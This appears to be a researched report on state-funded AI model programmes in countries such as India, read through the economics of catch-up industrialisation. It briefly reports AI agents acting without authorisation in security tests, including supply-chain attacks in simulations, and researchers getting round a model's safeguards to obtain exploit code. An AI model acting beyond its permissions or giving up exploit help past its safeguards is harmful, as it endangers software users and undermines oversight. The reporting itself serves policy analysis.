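# Catch-up industrialisation and the spread of capable AI model training to states without frontier safety institutions

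## What counts as a capable model, a state-backed programme and a safety institution

India is one of many countries outside the United States and China whose governments now pay for AI models of their own. Its cabinet approved a national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, in March 2024, with a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about $1.2 billion), according to the government's press office, PIB. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, received the largest early grant of computing power, the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* put the subsidy at ₹98.68 crore (roughly $11 million), or 40 per cent of the project's cost. In March 2026 the company released Sarvam 105B, a language model trained entirely in India that anyone can download. Its announcement, *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, takes eighteen minutes to read and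 has one paragraph on the models' safety training.

The spread of AI model training resembles what economists call catch-up industrialisation, in which a late-developing country grows by borrowing technology, usually with the state or banks supplying what the market lacks. Many countries acquired steel, car and chip industries this way. Success depends on absorptive capacity, meaning the skills and organisation that a country or firm needs to use, adapt and improve technology invented elsewhere. The leading AI developers and a few governments have also built up methods for finding out whether a model could help someone do serious harm. A country that learns to train capable models may not absorb these methods as well.

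### How developers make a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Sarvam 105B has 105 billion of them. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. Sarvam AI used 12 trillion tokens for the 105B model and 16 trillion for the smaller Sarvam 30B. A developer who starts pre-training with random parameters is training from scratch.

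Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the process takes. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that each token passes through and D is the number of tokens. N can be much smaller than the advertised size, because many large models have a "mixture-of-experts" design that routes each token through only part of the network. Sarvam 30B has 2.4 billion active parameters. Its pre-training therefore took about 6 × 2.4 billion × 16 trillion, or 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, leaving aside the later stages. For scale, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, some forty times more.

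Most developers take an existing model, called the base model, and train it further on new data. This is fine-tuning, and it costs a small fraction of what the original training did. In distillation, the new data are a stronger model's answers to a large number of prompts sent by the developer. These categories can overlap, because a model trained "from scratch" starts with random parameters, but its training data may include machine-generated text. Sarvam AI, like many developers, used a good deal of this synthetic data in pre-training.

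A model's weights are its trained parameters. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and its developer cannot recall it afterwards. Both Sarvam models are open-weight, under a licence that allows commercial use.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models in existence at a given date. A capable model is any general-purpose model that can do skilled work, including work that could cause serious harm, even if it is far behind the frontier. Sarvam 105B was not a frontier model when it was released. In the company's own comparison with larger models from the spring of 2025, its results were mixed. It scored 78.7 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, against 75.4 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software, it scored 45 per cent against Claude's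 66.6. *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* (Kanchwala) reports benchmarks on which a November 2026 upgrade performed about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It is harder to tell whether the model is capable of causing serious harm, because a GPQA score is decent evidence of scientific knowledge but poor evidence of whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's network.

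### Running, adapting and training

When officials or journalists say a country "has" AI, they may mean that someone there can run a model, adapt one or train one. Sarvam AI, for example, did all three within eighteen months.

Running a model, or inference, means loading its finished weights onto chips and answering requests. In November 2026 Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that does this on chips in India. According to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026), customers can choose Sarvam 105B or one of several foreign open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro from China and Google's Gemma 4. The Chinese models caused an online backlash, which Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) attributed to Sarvam's role as a champion of Indian AI independence. The critics were partly right, because a country does not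 learn how to build new models by hosting alone. But a country that hosts downloaded weights keeps its users' requests on domestic machines, and the foreign developer cannot switch the service off.

Earlier, in May 2025, the company released Sarvam-M, which it had adapted from a 24-billion-parameter base model by the French firm Mistral, according to NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m*. Sarvam AI's technical post, *Sarvam-M*, describes supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by reinforcement learning, in which software checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. The company's model card, also titled *Sarvam-M*, lists average gains over the base model of 20 per cent on Indian-language benchmarks and 21.6 per cent on mathematics. On school mathematics problems in Indian languages written in Latin script, the gain was 86 per cent. These are large improvements for modest effort,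 though Mistral had paid for the training that gave the model most of its knowledge. A developer that adapts a model can also affect its safety, since further training can strengthen or remove the model's refusals.

Training from scratch is the most demanding of the three. It takes a data pipeline, a large cluster that stays up for weeks or months, and engineers who can tell why a run is going wrong. Sarvam AI developed every stage in-house for its 2026 models, although Nvidia supplied the chips and some of the software libraries. A white paper from India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser points out that choices made during design and training shape a model's performance and risks in everything that others later build on it. The company that trains a model makes those choices and can make them again at a larger scale. Sarvam has announced a model with more than a trillion parameters,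 according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*.

Governments do not always disclose which of these abilities they have paid for. Pakistan's IT ministry reported in its 2024–25 yearbook that it had developed a large language model. *Pakistan Says It Has Built Its Own AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the entry gives neither the model's name nor its size, and does not say whether the ministry built it from scratch or adapted someone else's. The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the most careful public attempt to sort such cases. It labels a model "trained from scratch" only if the project trained new base weights. Any other model gets a lesser label, down to "deployed" if the project has disclosed no modification, and its entry must name the base model or say "not specified".

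### Which programmes are state-backed

A state-backed model programme is a project in which a government funds, commissions or supplies computing power for a domestic general-purpose model. Politicians and companies usually call this "sovereign AI", a term with many definitions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a state's capacity to make independent decisions about developing, deploying and governing AI in its jurisdiction. No state outside the two leading powers comes close to that in all three areas. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, prefers the term "partial sovereignty". Its account of India fits the term, since the country has domestic language models and public computing clusters but relies on American chips and, for much of the industry, American cloud services.

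State backing is comparatively easy to test. To enter the CNAS index, a project needs a documented government instrument, such as a contract or a budget line, and a material contribution, which can be cash, land, tax credits or time on a public cluster. Endorsements and "strategic partnerships" in press releases do not qualify, and neither do contracts that merely buy access to a commercial chatbot. The floor for a model project with a published budget is $250,000 of public money, which CNAS deliberately set low to avoid confusing a country's means with its ambition. The number of programmes is therefore a very poor guide to how many states can train a capable model, because a project can qualify with only enough public money for a respectable fine-tune.

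### Safety practice and the bodies that check it

Safety practice is what a developer does to find and limit serious harm. It has five main elements:

- tests for dangerous capabilities, for example whether the model can give real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon
- adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which people or programs try to trick the model into misbehaving
- protection of the weights against theft
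- conditions for release, settled in advance, that a model must meet before the public gets it
- reporting of incidents after release

Some of this is now required by law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, and the EU requires risk assessment and mitigation for models with systemic risk.

Sarvam AI's paragraph covers part of the list. The company built a training set of risky requests, some specific to India, and added trick prompts found through automated red-teaming. It based its rules for the model's conduct on documents published by frontier developers. The announcement's sections on training and benchmarks describe no test of whether the model would help with weapons or hacking. Such tests matter more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer's last chance to act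 on the results is before release.

A frontier safety institution is a public body with the staff, access and standing to test advanced models for severe risks. The best-known example is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which then-prime minister Rishi Sunak announced in November 2023. AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Eastern Eye reported that it tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta before their wider deployment. The UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and the strength of a model's safeguards among the subjects tested. In September 2026, AISI published simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than the company's earlier models had. The work needs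 secure facilities as well as skilled people, because models can act without permission during tests. AISI has had to publish an incident report on an agent that did so in one of its own routine cyber tests.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Commerce Department formed in 2025 out of the former US AI Safety Institute. It has relied largely on voluntary agreements with developers. That year it also published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek models, which it could do without DeepSeek's help because the weights were open. Many national programmes also release open-weight models, so access is a smaller obstacle to evaluating them than a shortage of staff and standing.

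A state can have a data-protection authority, an AI ethics council and a national AI strategy, all of which resemble a safety institution, and still employ nobody who could run a dangerous-capability test. Data-protection authorities can have real power, and Italy's forced ChatGPT offline in the country for some weeks in 2023. But its complaint concerned the legal basis for collecting personal data and the lack of age checks, so it did not have to judge whether the model could help a chemist make a nerve agent. AI ethics councils give advice and typically have no laboratory. Stanford HAI cautions that its map of national AI strategies shows policy intent rather than progress, and names implementation and regulatory capacity as the next challenge, particularly in Africa.

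### What "lower-capacity" means

A lower-capacity state is one that is short of public revenue, research staff or regulatory skill. These shortages tend to occur together, and they are reflected in how much AI computing hardware states have. By Stanford HAI's count, Europe and Central Asia had 44 state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in 2025, while Latin America and the Caribbean had 8, the Middle East and North Africa 3 and South Asia 2.

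Wealth is an unreliable guide to safety capacity. The United Arab Emirates is rich, and a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, then among the largest open-weight models, in September 2023. Oil income can pay for chips and foreign engineers, but it takes longer to assemble public testers who can recognise a dangerous result and report it even when their own government owns the laboratory. India is far poorer per head but has many engineers. It announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, though an announcement alone does not provide staff, access to models or standing. A small state cannot make OpenAI submit to tests, but if it funds a model itself, it can make tests a condition of the computing time it grants.

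### The claim in four steps

The worry about these programmes is really a chain of four claims:

1. State-backed programmes create real training capacity in countries that lacked it.
2. The models that come out are capable enough to matter.
3. Safety practice in those countries lags behind the ability to train.
4. The result is additional risk, beyond what existing models, including downloadable ones, already make possible.

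Each can fail while the others hold. A programme may pay for chips and a launch event but produce only a lightly altered foreign model. Or the training may be genuine and the model harmless. India's government launched Chariot-1 on 26 November 2026, and IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that it was pre-trained from scratch. But the language model has only 11 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active, according to Faisal's *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (2026), and its selling points are Indian scripts and speech. Safety practice may also turn out to be easy to borrow, as Sarvam AI's use of published rules hints.

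The fourth claim is the easiest to overlook. Token Factory offers Sarvam 105B alongside DeepSeek V4 Pro, and someone looking for a model to misuse could have downloaded the Chinese one without help from the IndiaAI Mission. If Sarvam 105B is the weaker model, poor safety practice in making it may be regrettable but make little difference to what that person could do. Safety practice would matter more if a programme's later models overtook the open-weight ones or could do something those cannot.

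The argument needs all four claims to be true, so it is weaker than any one of them. If each claim had a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, the whole argument would have about a 24 per cent chance. The first two claims also make the third less secure, because the engineers who make them true are the people best placed to make the third false, if anyone asks them to.

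## How late industrialisers borrow and absorb technology

The claim that state programmes create real training capacity depends on an old idea in economic history that a country that industrialises late can borrow technology that earlier industrialisers had to invent. Germany, Russia, Japan and South Korea did this. Many other countries tried and got far less for their money, and economists have spent much of the past seventy years trying to explain why.

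### The advantages of starting late

The American economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915) that industrialising first had put Britain at a disadvantage. British railways used small freight wagons, and the sidings, terminals and loading gear all fitted them, so buying bigger wagons alone brought little gain. Germany built its railways later and could design them for larger wagons. Veblen also noted that Germany had adopted British machinery without the political habits that had developed alongside it in Britain. The economist Yang Xiaokai later turned this concern into a general warning about copying technology without institutions.

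The version most economists know comes from Alexander Gerschenkron's *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), a book of essays whose title piece dates from 1952. Gerschenkron argued that a backward country may develop quite differently from the industrial countries before it because of its backwardness. He therefore thought it only a half-truth that, as Marx put it, an industrial country shows a less developed one "a picture of the latter's future".

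Gerschenkron used "backward" as a relative term. France became backward when British industry took off, even though France had not declined. A latecomer's one benefit was that it could take over a backlog of inventions all at once, and the backlog grew with every year of waiting. As it grew, so did the tension between a country's actual state and its potential, until a government or a group of bankers made the effort to close the gap. Industry then grew in what Gerschenkron called a "great spurt". St John (2021), in *Gerschenkron's Model of Industrialization in the Context of Economic Backwardness*, reports that industrial output rose by 2 to 3 per cent a year in Britain's industrial revolution, about 6 per cent in Germany's and 8 per cent in Russia in the 1890s.

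Gerschenkron went on to make several more specific propositions. The more backward a country was when its spurt began,

- the faster its industry grew
- the larger its plants and firms were
- the more it made producer goods, such as steel and machinery, rather than consumer goods, such as cloth
- the more it relied on borrowed, capital-intensive technology
- the harder its government squeezed household consumption
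- the less its farmers mattered as customers for industry
- the more it depended on banks or the state for capital and direction.

Gerschenkron argued that poor countries bought expensive machines because factory labour was scarce, even where people were plentiful and wages low. Many Russian workers, for example, were peasants who came to town to earn some money and then went home to the village. Large plants similarly made the most of the few competent managers, some of whom came from abroad. Latecomers favoured steel and engineering because the technology they could borrow was improving fastest in those industries.

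Gerschenkron thought that a country could industrialise by finding substitutes for conditions that Britain had started with and it lacked. British firms had drawn on private wealth and reinvested their profits. German firms had less of either, so investment banks lent to them and took a share in running them. Russia's banks were too weak for that, so the state supported industry instead. In the 1890s, under the finance minister Sergei Witte, it subsidised firms, placed orders with them and built railways. By the time of a second spurt, from 1906 to 1914, growth had strengthened Russian banks enough for them to take over part of the state's role, even though strong banks were supposed to be a precondition for growth.

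A government that buys AI chips for start-ups because private investors will not is taking an approach similar to Witte's in industrialising Russia. The IndiaAI Mission's grant of computing power to Sarvam AI is a small example.

### How well the theory fits Europe

The theory is attractive partly because it organises so many national histories. Historians have had sixty years to test it against those histories, with mixed results.

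Good (1973), in *Backwardness and the Role of Banking in Nineteenth-Century European Industrialization*, tested Gerschenkron's claim about banks on eight countries. If it was right, banks should have mattered most in moderately backward countries such as Germany, and less in England, which did not need them, and in Russia, where they were too weak. During the industrial spurt, bank assets as a share of national output grew by 6.3 per cent a year in Germany and 4.8 per cent in Belgium, compared with 2.4 per cent in England and 1.3 per cent in Russia. Only France, at 2 per cent, did not fit the pattern.

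But the size of the banks is evidence against Gerschenkron's view. Twenty years into their industrial spurts, Germany and Belgium each had bank assets worth 16 per cent of national output, while England had 30 per cent, Russia 23 and Sweden 74. Good suspected that banking had been spreading across Europe anyway, and that German banks grew quickly because they had to catch up with industry's demands. He allowed that the banks' guidance may have mattered more than their size. His figures are rough because he extrapolated most of them from nearby years, but the differences are large enough to hold even with considerable error. Munro, an economic historian at Toronto, concluded that the German investment banks were important in some sectors, mainly those that needed very large fixed investments, but that Gerschenkron's influence has led people to exaggerate their role.

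There is also evidence against the idea of a sudden leap. Barsby (1969), in *Economic Backwardness and the Characteristics of Development*, put several of Gerschenkron's propositions into testable form and, as Good reports, concluded that the later countries had been absorbing modern machinery gradually before their rapid growth began. Italy was backward by any of Gerschenkron's measures, yet its industry grew by a fairly modest 6.7 per cent a year between 1896 and 1908. Gerschenkron blamed the Italian government for favouring the wrong industries and encouraging railway building too early. He may have been right, but a theory is hard to refute if bad policy can explain every exception. Japan, often the textbook example of a latecomer, began with silk and cotton rather than steel.

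St John's more basic objection is that Gerschenkron defined backwardness by the absence of conditions that Britain had enjoyed, without ever studying Britain closely. Historians still disagree about what those conditions were. It is also unclear who in a backward country works out what is missing and picks the substitute. If managers are scarce, it seems strange to put them in a giant steelworks, though governments have other reasons for wanting such plants.

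*Alexander Gerschenkron* (Fishlow 2003), a review essay on Gerschenkron's book, makes the most useful criticism for anyone judging AI programmes. Albert Fishlow admired the theory but pointed out that it pays little attention to the interests competing to control an interventionist state, and that failures were never central to it. The successes are a biased sample, so Germany's banks and Russia's ministries show that substitutes can work but give little indication of how often a government that tries one will succeed.

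### What a borrower has to bring

In *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986), the Stanford economist Moses Abramovitz tried to explain why the advantage of backwardness works for some countries and not others. He looked at about a century of productivity data for a group of countries that are now industrialised. Those that started with lower productivity tended to grow faster, but the convergence was strong only in the first 25 years after the Second World War, so a large gap was evidently not enough. A country also needed "social capability", a term from Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky's work on Japan. This includes education, experience of running large organisations, and political and financial institutions. The countries with the best prospects were technologically behind but socially advanced, like much of Western Europe in 1950.

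The evidence for convergence comes from countries that had already caught up, but across the world as a whole the gap between the richest and poorest countries has widened. *Innovation and catching-up* (Fagerberg and Godinho, 2003) cites the historian David Landes's estimate that the ratio of income per head between the richest and the poorest country was about 5 to 1 some 250 years ago and had since reached 400 to 1. Abramovitz admitted that nobody knew quite how to measure social capability. This is a serious weakness, because people can easily infer that a country was capable simply from the fact that it caught up.

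Fagerberg and Srholec (2020), in *Capabilities, Competitiveness, Nations*, contrast Abramovitz's broad social capabilities with the narrower "technological capabilities". A national AI programme can acquire some technological capabilities fairly quickly by hiring engineers and giving them chips, but a regulator that can say no to a minister belongs to the broader social capabilities.

In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), a study of South Korea, the economist Alice Amsden argued that the latecomers of the twentieth century grew by learning to use other people's technology rather than by inventing their own, and that much of this learning took place on the shop floor. Hyundai, for example, started by assembling Ford cars in 1968. In the mid-1970s it brought out its own model, the Pony, with an Italian body design and a Japanese engine, and it did not make an engine of its own design until 1991. By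 comparison, Sarvam AI went from adapting a French base model to releasing models trained from scratch in ten months.

Many governments subsidised industry in those years, but Amsden argued that Korea stood out because its government expected results in return. It owned the banks, and it could cut off cheap credit to a firm that missed its export targets or let a successful one into a profitable new industry. (South Korea's current AI contest, which drops the weakest teams in stages, is somewhat similar.) The policy led to expensive mistakes, including a good deal of idle heavy industry by the end of the 1970s. Still, exports were a good measure of performance, because foreign customers had to want the goods. An AI benchmark is easier to game, since a developer can train towards the test.

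Korea also shows why a country might do its own research when it could buy the results. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who made "absorptive capacity" a standard term in 1990, argued that a firm's own research helps it recognise and use what outsiders discover. A government could defend a mediocre national model on the same grounds, because training the model may help its engineers understand later foreign papers much better.

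Some latecomers have caught up by skipping a stage or taking a different route from the leader, which is often called leapfrogging. Keun Lee, a Korean economist, has studied such cases, and compared several Korean industries in a 2001 paper with Chaisung Lim. Samsung entered the memory-chip business in 1983 with a design licensed from the American firm Micron, skipping the earlier generations. In mobile phones, Korea bet on CDMA, a digital standard that the established producers had not yet commercialised, and had a working network by 1996. Lee's later work with Franco Malerba describes "windows of opportunity" that open for latecomers when technology, demand or government policy changes, though firms need the skills to use them.

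Lee also found, using American patents, that Korea and Taiwan did well by moving into technologies with short life cycles, such as electronics. When knowledge goes out of date quickly, the incumbents' long experience is worth less. This is encouraging for a country entering AI, but it conflicts with the best-known mathematical model of catching up.

### The gap between leader and follower

That model comes from Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps started from American farmers. The better educated ones took up new techniques earlier, because they could read the technical literature and tell good ideas from bad, while their neighbours sensibly waited to see what happened. The two economists turned this into an equation:

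dA/dt = f(h) × (T − A)

Here A is the level of technology in use, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. T is the level that would be in use if every new technique spread instantly. The letter h stands for the education of the people in a position to innovate, and f(h) is the speed at which they close the gap between A and T. This speed is zero if h is zero and rises with h. Nelson and Phelps had in mind a single economy and its stock of available knowledge, but later economists often treat T as the world frontier and A as the level in a follower country, as the rest of this discussion does.

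Suppose the frontier grows at a constant rate g. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the follower's growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = f(h) × (T − A)/A

A follower that is far behind has a large gap on the right-hand side, so it grows quickly. As it catches up, the gap shrinks and its growth slows. This goes on until the follower is growing at exactly g, when the gap stops changing. Setting the left-hand side equal to g and rearranging gives the long-run gap:

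(T − A)/A = g/f(h)

The follower's level as a share of the frontier, A/T, is then f/(f + g), so a follower never fully catches up while the frontier is moving. The gap narrows with better education and widens with faster growth at the frontier. The table gives examples. Its last column, ln(1 + g/f)/g, is the number of years since the frontier was at the follower's current level.

| Frontier growth, g | Closing speed, f | Gap, (T − A)/A | Follower's level as share of frontier | Years behind |
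|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 71% | 17 |
| 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 45% | 13 |
| 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 71% | 6 |

When frontier growth rises from 2 to 6 per cent a year, the follower falls from 71 to 45 per cent of the frontier level. To get back to 71 per cent, it would have to triple the rate at which it closes the gap, which would be hard to achieve through schooling.

The last column shows the opposite trend. When the frontier grows faster, the follower is further behind in level but fewer years behind, 13 instead of 17. This bears on the second claim, that the models are capable enough to matter. Suppose a technology becomes dangerous at twice today's frontier level. At 2 per cent growth, the leader reaches that level in 35 years and the follower in 51. At 6 per cent, the leader takes 12 years and the follower 25. A national AI programme can therefore fall further behind the best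 models every year and still reach any fixed level of danger sooner than it would if the frontier advanced more slowly.

The numbers are illustrative, and the model is simple, leaving out fixed costs and any attempt at secrecy at the frontier. It also describes the long run, whereas most national AI programmes are only a few years old. With a closing speed of 0.05, half of any initial departure from the long-run path remains after 14 years.

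Economists still use the basic idea. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) builds a more detailed version from the decisions of individual firms. In this model too, follower countries end up growing at the frontier's rate, and how far behind they remain depends on education, management, credit and institutions. The paper adds the problem of "inappropriate technology", meaning frontier techniques that do not suit conditions in poorer countries. A language model that handles Hindi badly is a fair example, and fixing it is one of the better reasons for a national programme. The paper also discusses earlier work on why some countries get stuck after a good start. Imitation stops being enough as a country nears the frontier, and large firms that profited from imitation may use their power to prevent the switch to innovation.

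### How quickly technologies have spread

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, over the past two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies arrived sooner. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries.

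A technology can arrive in a country without being widely used. A country with one telephone exchange in the capital has adopted the telephone, but hardly anyone there can make a call. Comin and Martí Mestieri studied arrival and use separately in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018). They found that over two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries in how long new technologies took to arrive narrowed, while the gap in how intensively people used them widened. In a 2013 version, they calculated that these two trends together explained 80 per cent of the widening income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

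Acemoglu and colleagues show that countries with higher income per head have long made more use of new technology, including telegrams in 1900, telephone lines in 1950 and the internet in 2000. They note that these correlations do not establish which caused which.

Military technologies also spread unevenly. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Very few navies have mastered aircraft carriers, which require a great deal of money and a new way of fighting. Nuclear weapons cost a lot but require less reorganisation. Suicide bombing is cheap, but some older militant groups with settled routines never adopted it, while newer groups did. In 2018, Horowitz wrote that he expected commercial demand to help AI spread, because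 armed forces could draw on technology that companies had already paid to develop.

Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country can be very good at inventing general-purpose technologies but slow to spread them. These are technologies, such as electricity and computers, that many industries can use. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and got machine tools into factories across the economy. Ding thinks this did more for American growth than any single leading industry. Similarly, Japan did not overtake the United States a century later, despite its strength in chips and consumer electronics.

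Ding's argument gives governments less reason to expect that a national model will make their countries rich. Most of the economic benefit would come from getting AI into hospitals, farms and offices, where a foreign model may work just as well. The argument is less reassuring about risk, because a few people with one capable model could carry out a serious cyberattack even in a country without the millions of competent users needed for AI to raise productivity.

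### Where model training fits and where it does not

AI is unusually easy to borrow in some ways. Researchers have published the main methods for training language models and much of the code, so a new team can start with a great deal of what the pioneers learned. The leading companies now keep more to themselves, but latecomers have dealt with secrecy before. Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843, yet its rivals still industrialised, partly with the help of smugglers.

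Model weights can be copied, which has no real precedent in steel or cars. A Russian factory owner had to buy each machine and then find people who could run it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets a perfect copy, which performs as well in Nairobi as in Paris on the same chips. The 45-year adoption delay that Comin and Hobijn found can shrink to an afternoon. However, downloading a model does not teach anyone how to train one, whereas Korean engineers learned about cars by building them, badly at first.

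The speed of the AI frontier is harder to fit into the older theories. A steelworks earns money for decades, long enough for a latecomer to make mistakes and recover, but a language model can be out of date within a year. Nelson and Phelps's equation implies that a frontier this fast leaves followers far behind. Lee's evidence suggests that fast change helps them catch up, because the leaders' old models lose their value too. I think the two are compatible if the newcomer can afford to keep training new models.

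 Samsung could, and paid for one generation of memory chips after another through years of losses.

The very high fixed cost of training makes catching up in AI less gradual than in Nelson and Phelps's model, where the follower closes its gap a little each year. A developer that can afford only half of a large training run has to settle for a smaller model or adapt someone else's. Gerschenkron's latecomers also needed banks and ministries to help pay for expensive plant, but their governments could protect the new mills with tariffs, which are much harder to impose on models that can be downloaded for free.

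Horowitz's two conditions, money and organisational capacity, suggest that running or adapting an open-weight model should spread almost everywhere, because it is cheap and requires little organisational capacity. Training a large model from scratch is expensive but takes a fairly small team, which favours rich states. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities costs far less than training it, but somebody must have the authority to delay a release that a minister has already announced. If Horowitz is right, a rich state with weak institutions could start training large models well before it can test them.

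## State-backed model programmes as industrial policy

Governments have moved into AI quickly. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) reports that the number of state-backed projects in the CNAS index grew from one in January 2023 to 184 in 67 countries by mid-2026. Governments launched 41 of these in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024 but fewer than the 51 launched in the previous six months.

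### What the count includes

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* indexes only projects that have both material public support and an explicit link to national strategic interests. The projects can supply computing power, models or data, and most do not involve a model. Infrastructure, such as data centres and schemes that give researchers computing time, made up 80 per cent of new projects in the first half of 2026, up from 62 per cent in the previous half-year.

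About 60 projects in the index, or 32 per cent, involve a model. Developers trained a model from scratch in 21 of them, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Those 21 projects, about a ninth of the index, are its best evidence that state programmes create training capacity.

Ten countries first entered the index in early 2026. Five are in Asia and the Pacific (Pakistan, Nepal, Cambodia, the Philippines and Papua New Guinea), three in Latin America and the Caribbean (Uruguay, Paraguay and the Dominican Republic) and two in Africa (Ghana and Egypt). CNAS describes them all as lower- and middle-income economies, although the World Bank has classed Uruguay as high-income for more than a decade. Forty per cent of the countries in the index have a single project, while ten countries have nearly 40 per cent of the projects. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 per cent of disclosed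 investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds.

CNAS counts projects of very different sizes as one each, including a €25 million French supercomputer extension with 112 AMD chips, a $3.54 billion cloud in Abu Dhabi, and a health-computing centre in Spain that has a $97.1 million budget but has not yet specified its chips. It labels projects "operational" or "in development", but an operational model may be poor or have no users. CNAS warns that its investment totals mix announced plans, signed contracts and money that governments have already spent.

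The total also depends on who is counting. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) put it at about 135 projects in 46 countries. Ten new entrants cannot explain the whole rise from 46 countries to 67, so part of the apparent growth probably comes from a wider search or a different definition.

### Why governments want their own models

Governments give four main reasons for these projects: language, industry, security and the fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off. These reasons call for quite different amounts of training capacity.

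Supporting local languages requires the least training capability. Sarvam AI's first model showed that a developer can improve a foreign model's Hindi or Tamil a good deal by adapting it. Industrial projects often adapt foreign models too. South Korea has a model for shipbuilding, Taiwan has one for finance, and Turkey funds models for health and finance. Firms in these industries hold data that they do not want to send abroad, but they could keep it in the country by running any model, including a foreign one, on domestic machines.

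Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, from scratch. The canton of Ticino then fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned version translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout. This shows that a weaker model can be good enough for a particular job, though a fine-tuned Llama might have done as well.

Security and the fear of being cut off from foreign models make a stronger case for domestic training. A government that worries about losing a foreign AI service can download open weights and keep them. It needs to train its own models only if it also expects foreign developers to stop publishing good ones, or if it needs abilities that no published model has. CNAS thinks more countries now train from scratch because they fear being cut off. For America's allies, that fear was largely hypothetical until June 2026.

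### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which the company rated above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release. Only a small group of partners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive cyber security.

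Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The order was an export control, so foreigners could use the models only with a government licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

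The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Officials were unmoved, and one called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours" to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Nearly 80 cyber security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions.

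Foreign governments had more reason to care about how quickly the models were withdrawn than about who was right about the safeguards. Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* reports that EU and American officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme, but that the US made no commitment. The first trusted partners were American. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reports that the US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some of them on 26 June.

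The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised the US government earlier access to new models for testing, prompt warnings about serious ways round its safeguards, and computing power for government research.

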